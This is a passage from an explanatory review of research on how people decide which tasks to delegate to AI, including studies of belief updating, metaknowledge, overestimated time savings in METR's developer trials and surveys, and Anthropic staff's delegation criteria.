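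Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight language models, all now obsolete. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but came last for users who would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. In that second case, however, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs. This is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, especially as BERT's estimates stood in for what people believed. The findings about how people generalise will probably stay relevant longer than the ranking of models.

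People may generalise more widely about a system they have used for a while. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Carrying beliefs into an unrelated task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this with 240 people who used one AI assistant for three unrelated tasks. The assistant was simulated, and the researchers had written its answers in advance. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in random order, with ten trials of each. In each trial they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance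 that the AI would be right next time.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which seems too strict. A system that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants had no other information about this AI. Some of the carryover may come from differences between people, since those who generally trusted automation started every task with higher estimates. The analysis adjusted for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking, but apparently not for this general trust.

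Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. The benchmark is Bayes' rule, which tells you how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief. Here it treats the starting belief as if it came from n imaginary earlier answers. After the t-th real answer, the belief should change by

(result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts at 70%, with n = 4, and the AI gets its first answer wrong. The belief should change by (0 − 0.70) ÷ 5 = −0.14, which takes it to 56%. On average, participants moved only 52% as far as they should have, which would leave this person at about 63%. If the AI gets three of its first ten answers right, the belief should have fallen to 41%. At the participants' rate it would still be at about 55%, well above the AI's true accuracy of 30%.

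The researchers worked out n for each person and task by asking what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. People changed their beliefs about half as much as their earlier answers implied. Many of those answers were unusable, and the strictest analysis covers fewer than half of the trials, but looser analyses gave similar rates of 47% to 49%. Errors in measuring n would tend to make people seem slower to change their beliefs than they are, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

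A 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised people's odds of delegating by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. You would expect this if people compare the AI with themselves and pick whichever they think is better.

*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an earlier, preregistered experiment with 611 people on whether an AI's errors on one task change how much people use it for another. Participants played farmers who had to predict how much water two invented crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. They got a useful hint for the easy crop, to focus on the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to work out the pattern for the hard crop themselves. After seeing the AI's record on both crops, they chose in each round whether to use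 its prediction or their own.

The AI made the best possible predictions for both crops in some groups and for only one crop in others. If people judged each task separately, which economists call choice independence, the AI's errors on one crop wouldn't affect how often they delegated predictions for the other. Erlei and colleagues also varied the unpredictable part of the crops' water needs, which was a small deviation every round in one version and usually zero but occasionally large in the other.

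| Crop on which the AI is equally good throughout | Type of random deviation | Delegated when the AI is also good at the other crop | Delegated when the AI is bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% (not significant) |
| Hard | Large, occasional | 71% | 82% |

Bad experiences with the AI on one task could change how much people delegated another, but not always in the same direction. The AI's errors on the hard crop made people delegate the easy one less, although the AI was just as good at it. Its errors on the easy crop had no clear effect in one version and made people delegate the hard crop more in the other, which surprised the researchers.

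Beliefs about accuracy explain only part of this. In the version with occasional large deviations, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop were about the same whether or not it was bad at the hard one. But when it was bad at the hard crop, they delegated the easy one less and rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy overall. A general loss of trust may therefore reduce delegation even when people judge the AI's accuracy on a task correctly.

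When the AI was as good as possible at both crops, the type of random deviation didn't significantly affect delegation in the main comparison. But after adjusting for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers, Erlei and colleagues found that people delegated the hard crop more when there was a small deviation every round. The constant deviations seem to have lowered people's confidence in themselves without raising their confidence in the AI.

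### Not knowing which answers one will get wrong

People with accurate beliefs about the AI can still delegate the wrong tasks if they don't know their own weaknesses. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Participants labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten options for each and earning five cents per correct answer. One group could hand any photograph to an image-recognition AI whose overall accuracy they knew, and they still got paid if the AI was right.

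The researchers also worked out what would have happened if the AI had done the delegating. The AI scored how likely each of its answers was to be correct. When a score was below the average accuracy of people working alone, the researchers replaced the AI's answer with a participant's.

| Who classifies | Photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
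| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate raised people's scores by only 2.4 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. They would have done better by giving the AI every photograph. When the AI delegated to people, the result was close to the best possible score of 89.9%, which would require giving every photograph to whichever of the two would get it right.

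People delegated sensibly only among the easier photographs. They delegated about 2% of the photographs that everybody labels correctly, and more as the photographs got harder. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people label correctly, they delegated roughly 18% regardless of difficulty.

Participants kept most of the photographs they were likely to get wrong, and effort aversion explains this poorly. Handing over a photograph took one click, and handing over all 100 would have earned more than the average participant did on their own. Someone who only wanted to avoid work would have handed over all of them.

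In a second study of 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. They told one group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For another group, photographs were delegated automatically under the same rule. Both groups delegated much more than participants who had no rule, but their accuracy was only 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points higher, and only the second gain was significant. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues concluded that people lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know.

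That is probably only part of the explanation, because people were right more often when they were more certain. Among the photographs that people without a rule kept for themselves, they got 43% right at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. They still kept some of the photographs they were least certain about, even though the AI was right 77% of the time overall, so they also used what they knew badly. The AI may have done worse than 77% on the photographs that people found confusing, which would limit what they could gain by delegating them.

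The AI did better as the delegator because its confidence scores were accurate. Based on those scores, it could be expected to get about 77 of the 100 photographs right, and it did. An AI with the same score for every photograph couldn't have chosen well which ones to delegate. The 87% figure also comes from people who labelled all 100 photographs without knowing that the AI would use only some of their answers.

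Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, removed this second limitation in an experiment with 196 people. They trained an AI to estimate which distorted photographs a person was more likely than the AI to get right, and gave people a selection of those. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone. People given the AI's selection were also more satisfied with the task than people given a random one, whether or not they knew the AI had chosen the photographs.

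People may judge their own ability more accurately on tasks they know something about. When the AI in Erlei and colleagues' farming experiment made systematic errors on the easy crop, people who could beat it delegated 10% to 20% of their predictions, while those who couldn't delegated around 55%. On the hard crop, everyone delegated less when the AI made such errors, including people who were still worse than the AI.

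### When the AI has improved since the last try

Most of these mistakes can cause either over-delegation or under-delegation. Outdated opinions mainly cause under-delegation, because AI models improve quickly and people's views of them may not keep up. A worker who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 after finding invented figures in its summaries may still avoid AI for that reason.

Dreyfuss and Raux show how much a few bad answers can put people off. About 900 current or expecting parents saw failed conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to fit the seat or advice on baby food. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the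 more understandable kind. Only 1.3% (about 6 people) and 3.3% (about 15), respectively, went on to use it. Overall, most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents put off by a strange mistake probably missed out on good advice.

Slow updating would make such impressions last. Suppose a worker starts with a belief of 50% in an AI's accuracy on task B, held as firmly as if she had already seen four answers, and then sees an old model get 6 out of 20 right. By Bayes' rule, her belief falls to 33%. A new model then arrives that is right 90% of the time, and delegating task B is worthwhile if accuracy is above 80%. She needs to see more than 110 of the new model's answers before her belief passes 80% if she treats it as the same system as the old one, but only about a dozen if she forgets the old model and starts again from 50%. Both counts are for a worker who follows Bayes' rule, and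 people seem to update about half as fast.

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's answer after every trial, including the ones they did themselves. A worker who has stopped giving a task to AI may never see its answers, so her low opinion of it can last indefinitely. In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, the AI improves over time, and people who judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for humans adopt the AI later than they should. They then use it for too much, including tasks that humans still do better.

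The evidence that outdated beliefs cause under-delegation at work is indirect. The AI's accuracy stayed fixed in all of these experiments, and the parents made their choice within minutes of seeing the mistakes. A direct test would compare workers' beliefs with the AI's current accuracy and record when they last tried it on the task. Without such a test, it is hard to separate outdated beliefs from good reasons for not delegating, such as the time it takes to check the output.

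### Whether information and feedback help

If wrong beliefs cause bad choices, better information should improve those choices. The simplest kind is a record of how well the AI does on each task, and Erlei and colleagues gave participants a detailed one. Participants saw the AI's predictions and errors for 20 past rounds, and could look back at them during 10 practice rounds in which they compared its predictions with their own. When the AI was good at both crops, its average error on the easy one was about 2.5 units, compared with 8 or 9 for the participants. They still delegated the easy crop only about half the time. The information clearly wasn't enough to correct their choices, but the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it, because everyone received it.

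An overall accuracy figure is even less useful, because you can't tell from it which task to hand over. Participants in Fügener and colleagues' study knew the AI's overall accuracy and still delegated the hard photographs almost at random. Adding a rule for when to delegate helped a little. Presenting the AI as less like a person may help more. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 73% of the "black box" group chose the best plan, compared with 55% of the other group.

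The reminder experiments in the previous section give some support for feedback on one's own accuracy, since people made modestly better choices after predicting their scores and then seeing them. Those experiments used a memory task and didn't involve AI. A worker could try the same exercise by estimating how likely she and the AI each are to get a task right, then checking both. But few office tasks have an answer she can look up, so she would often have to do the work carefully herself to find out who was right.

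## The view that people overestimate what AI saves them

On this view, people know roughly what the AI can do but overestimate how much work it saves them. A worker who knows exactly how often she and the AI each get task B right can still delegate it by mistake. Delegating B saves her 15 in work but loses her 25 through extra errors, so if she expects to save 27, she will wrongly think it worthwhile.

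Researchers can test this view fairly directly by asking people to forecast how much time AI will save them and then timing the work. A team based mostly at Stanford University has done this with tasks that take a minute or two, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has done it with software developers working on their own projects.

### Predicted and actual use of AI on simple tasks

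In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered studies with 2,691 US adults in total. They wrote 12 pairs of tasks, each with an easy and a harder version, such as adding two numbers or seven, naming one Olympic medallist or five, and summarising 50 words or 200. People can finish any of the 24 tasks alone in under five minutes.

In Study 1, 498 people did four tasks each and could use a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared below the answer box. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group who only read the tasks had said they would prefer AI's help on 33% of them. The gap between use and stated preference was wider for the easy tasks (38% against 20%) than for the harder ones (57% against 46%). Almost nobody in the group that only read the tasks said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who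 had to find one used the chatbot.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 33% comes from asking people which method they would prefer, which isn't strictly a prediction of what they would do. The 47% counts everyone who sent the chatbot at least one message, including people who were just curious or who already had an answer and wanted to check it. Both differences could widen the gap. Having the chatbot on the page probably also mattered. One participant in a later study explained, "I used AI because it was there."

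### Predicted and actual savings

To test the forecasts, Study 2 had 600 people read the tasks and predict how much time and effort each would take, alone and with help. Some were asked about help from AI and others about help from a "highly intelligent" fellow participant. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who worked alone and who had to use the chatbot. They measured effort with five questions from the NASA questionnaire described earlier, averaging the ratings on a 1-to-7 scale. They removed wrong and careless answers, so the times are for acceptable work.

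| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easy tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower (70.2 seconds with it, 60.2 without). Among the harder tasks, AI saved about 89 seconds on writing a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on editing a rambling paragraph, but it added about 41 seconds when people had to name the colour made by mixing six others.

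People forecast their own time well. Nearly all of their error about time came from tasks done with AI, which took twice as long as they expected. Writing the request took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the whole task to take, and reading and using the answer took most of another 38 seconds. People seem to have thought of the few seconds the AI takes to answer and forgotten their own part in the job. They expected much less from human help, predicting that an intelligent fellow participant would cut the time only from 94 seconds to 83.

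People knew that using AI would take little effort, but they overestimated the effort of working alone. Yu and colleagues link this to earlier research in which people found unaided work less taxing than they had expected. Both this error and the one about time favour delegation, because a worker who dreads writing a report and forgets how long the prompt will take can overrate the AI's help.

The same team suggests another explanation for the error about time, which is that people mistake saved effort for saved time because a task that feels easy also feels short (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*). In this companion paper on 1,237 people, time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26), and AI reduced effort without reducing time overall. The most striking case was a logic puzzle, where people expected AI to save them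 more than two minutes but it made them almost two minutes slower, because GPT-4o tended to give long answers that they struggled to follow. The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require comparing two ways of working that take equally long and differ in effort.

### Why AI seemed to add effort in one study and save it in another

In Study 1, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone, but in Study 2 they reported much less. Both studies used the same tasks and chatbot, so one of these results must be misleading about how AI affects effort.

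| Average effort (1 to 7) | People chose the method (Study 1) | Researchers chose the method (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.99 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 2.11 | 1.74 |

This probably happened because people in Study 1 chose whether to use AI based on how hard they found the task. Someone who finds a sum easy does it alone and reports little effort, while someone who struggles with the same sum asks the AI. This moves the hard cases from the "alone" group to the AI group, which should lower the first group's average effort and raise the second's, and that matches the pattern in the table. In Study 3, people who found the tasks difficult were more likely to use AI. Some people may also have tried alone first and turned to the chatbot when they got stuck, so they spent effort on both.

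Study 2 is better evidence because random assignment prevents this sorting. In that study, AI significantly reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, which weakens Yu and colleagues' broader claim that people use AI on simple tasks even though it saves them neither time nor effort. Someone who gives a chatbot an easy sum may lose ten seconds but be glad not to have to think, and she has made a mistake only if she did it to save time.

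### Whether people who dislike thinking expect larger savings

Effort aversion could affect delegation partly through wrong forecasts, if people who dislike thinking also expect AI to save them more time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu and colleagues tested this with six statements that measure need for cognition, or how much a person likes to think. Two of the statements are worded the other way round, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun," so they reversed those scores before averaging to make a high score mean that the person likes to think.

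With this coding, the less people liked thinking, the more time they expected help to save them. The relationship was statistically significant but small, about 5 seconds per unit of the score. The main text mistakenly describes the score as "positively" predicting the expected saving. According to both the appendix and the paper's own interpretation, low scorers expected to save more.

This is weak evidence for the link. The analysis combined people who imagined help from AI with people who imagined help from another person, so the result may have little to do with AI. It also didn't compare the savings people expected with what they would actually have saved. People who dislike thinking may work more slowly alone, in which case they would be right to expect help to save them more. In Study 1, need for cognition also didn't predict who used the chatbot, whereas a positive attitude to AI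 did.

The companion paper doesn't settle the question. In it, Yu and colleagues report negative coefficients for two of the six statements, the ones about disliking thinking. These coefficients fit their conclusion if they reversed the scores and contradict it if they didn't, but they don't specify whether they did.

### What a little experience does

Study 3 tested whether using AI improves people's forecasts. Yu and colleagues had some of the 592 participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, and people who had started alone used it on 27.7%. Working alone first didn't reduce AI use below the control group's level, so the difference came from the early use of AI.

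The people who had started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people use AI because they overestimate what it saves them, and using it makes them overestimate the savings even more. The evidence for the second half of this loop is weaker than for the first. The researchers asked about speed only after the last task, so people may have been justifying what they had just done. They may also have kept using the chatbot simply because it was already open. Most people still agreed, correctly, that the easy tasks were quicker to do alone.

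The experiment also gave people little chance to learn how much time AI saved them, because the timer was hidden and nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Workers are usually in the same position. For example, someone who always uses AI for meeting notes hasn't recently seen how long they take to write by hand.

In all three studies, online participants with little reason to care about the result did trivial tasks in a chat window. GPT-4o is also long out of date, though a better model would do little to shorten the typing and reading that took up most of the time. An AI button inside an email program might shorten both a lot. Because the forecasts and the timings came from largely different people, the studies show that the average forecast was wrong, but they don't show whether the people with the worst forecasts used AI the most. An error of 48 seconds matters for work only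 if people are just as overoptimistic about tasks that take hours.

### Developers who were slower and thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first test of this view. Sixteen developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

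Software developers in a study by Becker and colleagues forecast that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The researchers also offered money for accurate predictions to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, whose forecasts were even further off, at savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

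The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. But like the participants in Yu and colleagues' studies, they misjudged the difference AI would make. Working on real tasks with and without AI gave them far more experience than those participants had, yet their estimate of the saving barely changed.

This bears on delegation because, when AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked or none. Access to an optional tool should slow people down only if they misjudge when it will help, or use it for some reason other than speed. Becker and colleagues looked at both possibilities. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and many kept using the code editor from the study, so they may have traded some speed for ease. Others admitted using AI more than usual because they were in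 an experiment, but they slowed down by about as much as the rest. Neither finding explains why the developers all thought they had saved time.

Screen recordings show some of the extra work the developers may have overlooked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. The AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help.

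The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates the range of results that repeated trials might find if they varied as much as medical and economic trials do. That range runs from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% chance of a slowdown. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI slowed developers down in general, even in early 2025. It is much better evidence that these developers misjudged the savings, since their forecast lies far outside METR's interval.

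### The tasks that developers kept out of the second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had begun to use AI coding agents. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that its results were unreliable.

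| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

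Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the study measures only the other seven, which take 14 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of 14%. Random assignment can't correct this because it only covers the tasks she submits.

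METR gives several reasons to think that developers really were faster by early 2026. The returning developers' results had moved from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up, although both of the later intervals include zero. Participants said in conversations and surveys that AI was helping them more. If the missing tasks and developers were the ones with the most to gain, the true savings are larger than the measured ones. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. It had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

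The argument from missing tasks depends on developers knowing where AI saves them time, which the first trial gave reason to doubt. If they held back tasks at random, or held back the ones they found most tedious, the result would be less biased. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds as much like a dislike of working without AI as a prediction that it would take longer.

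In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the second trial's data to compare tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour with all the others. AI cut the time by 12% on the first group and 5% on the rest. So developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's argument. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't estimate how uncertain the figures are.

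Developers also seem to have still been too optimistic. A 12% cut saves an hour only on a task that takes more than eight hours by hand. Some of the tasks may have been that long, but the average in the first trial was two hours.

### What workers said they saved in 2026

Trials had become harder to run, so between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how valuable the work was to respondents, their team or their managers, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable with AI.

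METR is wary of these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned to discount their impressions, or they may do different work. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR measured a slowdown among other developers.

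Even an honest answer can overstate what AI saves, as METR (2026) shows with an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she uses the spare time to make more of them, so that she now does four documents and eight code changes. There are three ways to state her gain:

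- Her old work would now take 6 hours, where it used to take 8, so she is 33% more productive.
- Her new work would have taken 12 hours without AI, where it now takes 8, which makes it 50%.
- If the value of her work is √(documents × code changes), it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

She will give the 50% figure if someone asks how long today's work would have taken without AI. The Census Bureau asked workers a similar question about the hours AI had saved them. The gap can be much larger when AI makes some tasks take almost no effort, because people start doing things they would never have bothered with before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, and truthfully report a huge saving even though the dashboard hardly mattered to the project.

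Such tasks seem to be common. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the work in 5,305 records of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The staff appeared to be between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, which METR treats as a rough upper limit. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and found that about half of the estimated time was for things they wouldn't have done without AI. Everyone who estimated their own speed-up also gave a lower figure than the model did.

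A saving on one part of a job can also shrink by the time it reaches the result. A note by METR from July 2026 gives a simple formula for researchers who write code:

gain in research output = (gain in code written) ^ (share of time spent coding)

If developers write eight times as much code, spend half their time coding and get no faster at anything else, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. AI may also create extra work for their colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Developers became more productive at coding, but once firms used agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. A developer who counted only her own hours would overestimate how much time the firm had saved.

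### The latest measurements

METR's most recent results suggest that AI now saves time, at least in AI research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot reported in November, gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not hold back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. But both groups used AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between the two models, not the time saved compared with working without AI.

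METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

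Overestimating what AI saves does less harm when the true saving is large. A developer who expects AI to halve her time on a task but saves only a third is still right to use it if the work is as good. The same optimism leads to a bad choice when the true saving is close to zero, as it was on Yu and colleagues' easy tasks, or when the saving has to make up for extra errors, as it does on task B.

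## The view that workers choose sensibly

A worker who hands over every dull task, without testing how well AI does it, may still be better off. Tasks often feel dull because they repeat, and a repetitive task tends to have clear instructions, many past examples and an obvious right answer. AI should do well at such a task, and the worker can check the result quickly. On this view, a worker's dislike of a task is a rough but useful guide to how reliably AI will do it. Workers can refine this guide as they learn where AI fails. Escaping unpleasant work is also a benefit in itself.

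### How good a guide dislike has to be

In the earlier example, handing over a task like A gains 17 and handing over one like B loses 10. Suppose that eight of a worker's ten dull tasks are like A and two are like B. Handing over all ten gains 116 (8 × 17 − 2 × 10), while a worker who knew which were which would hand over only the eight and gain 136. Knowing this adds only 2 per task, so if testing the AI would lose her more than that, she does better to hand over everything dull. Handing over all the dull tasks is better than keeping them all as long as more than about 37% (10/27) are like A. Testing is more worthwhile if the same tasks come up every week, because she can use the results each time.

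Some evidence suggests that AI is better at repetitive work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of trials in which engineers at a company programmed robots with and without an AI agent. Overall, the agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or write code that worked better. They did as well or better with the agent on both days in only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. One task is a small sample, but experienced developers describe the same pattern in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99. They considered agents suitable for straightforward, repetitive work and didn't use them for complex tasks or core business logic.

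### How Anthropic's staff said they choose

The most detailed account of how workers choose is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff using Claude Code from February and August that year. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

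In the interviews, staff described the kinds of task they usually delegate. Most of their criteria correspond to something in the benchmark.

| Tasks staff said they delegate | How this fits the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Checking costs little and catches more errors |
| Low in stakes, such as throwaway research code | Errors do little harm |
| Self-contained | The request is shorter and the AI is more likely to be right |
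| Simple, but outside the worker's expertise | The worker would be slow or make mistakes |
| Quicker to request than to do | The cost with AI is below the worker's own cost |
| Repetitive or boring | The AI saves effort, if the task is tiring as well as dull |

One engineer said that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Another didn't usually use it for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Staff mostly kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, though many expected to hand over more as the models improved.

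On average, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of their work they dislike in general. If they dislike 20% of it, dislike made a large difference to what they handed over, but if they dislike about 44%, it made none.

They also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. This included documentation, extra tests, small repairs and the kind of dashboard that METR calls a "Cadillac task". Nobody would do such work without AI, so the AI doesn't have to match a human's accuracy. Suppose a dashboard is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and requesting and checking it takes 5 worth of effort. Having Claude build it is worthwhile if it works more than half the time. The required success rate would be higher if somebody might rely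 on a dashboard with wrong figures, which could be worse than having none.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They may not all have meant the same thing by the phrase, since only some people would count a task that needs a light check. For the rest of their work, they generally worked alongside Claude and checked what it produced. A poor choice does less harm here than in the benchmark, because a worker who stays involved can take the task back when Claude is doing it badly.

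For most types of task, staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing much more. But some spent significantly longer when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they tested more thoroughly or persisted with problems they would once have abandoned, which doesn't suggest they were wrong to use it. Anthropic suspects that the people who saved time had picked tasks they could verify quickly, but it didn't test this.

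Anthropic also points out that its staff avoided the kinds of task on which AI had slowed METR's developers, such as those requiring a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large project. It suggests that choosing tasks well explains part of its staff's gains. This is plausible, but METR's developers were also free to work without AI, and they wrongly believed it had saved them time. Anthropic's productivity figures are self-reported too. The survey wasn't anonymous, the respondents work for the company that sells the tool, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones the staff used, so their criteria for delegating are likely to stay relevant longer than their list of tasks to keep for themselves.

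### Whether people follow the criteria they describe

People can be wrong about why they delegate, like the participants in the email study who ranked urgency first but mostly chose by effort. Anthropic's usage records fit what staff said about starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones. Between February and August 2025, the average difficulty of tasks in Claude Code rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 10 to 21. But the records don't show whether a task was boring or low-stakes, or which tasks people kept for themselves.

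Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found similar reasons in an independent survey of 203 other developers who use coding agents. Respondents most often worked without an agent because they could do the task more quickly or easily by hand (59%), wanted to learn from the problem or practise a skill (51%), or thought guiding the agent would be more work than the task itself (38%). More respondents used agents to complete tasks faster (80.3%) than to offload tedious work (63.5%).

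The developers also rated how independently they let agents work on 11 activities. They gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for planning (34%). But the activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. You might expect the activity to matter more if people based autonomy mainly on what AI does well, but "testing" covers both trivial and safety-critical work, and a developer who knows the difference will sensibly treat them differently. The remaining 70% of the variation could include many such adjustments, as well as noise.

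In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues directly recorded the behaviour of 73 students doing 16 small tasks in a web application, such as finding and deleting a post. They gave 50 of the students an AI assistant that could do the tasks on request. Students sent it about 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting records, and 0.25 for updating them. The differences weren't significant, although the researchers had expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations. About half of the variation came from differences between students.

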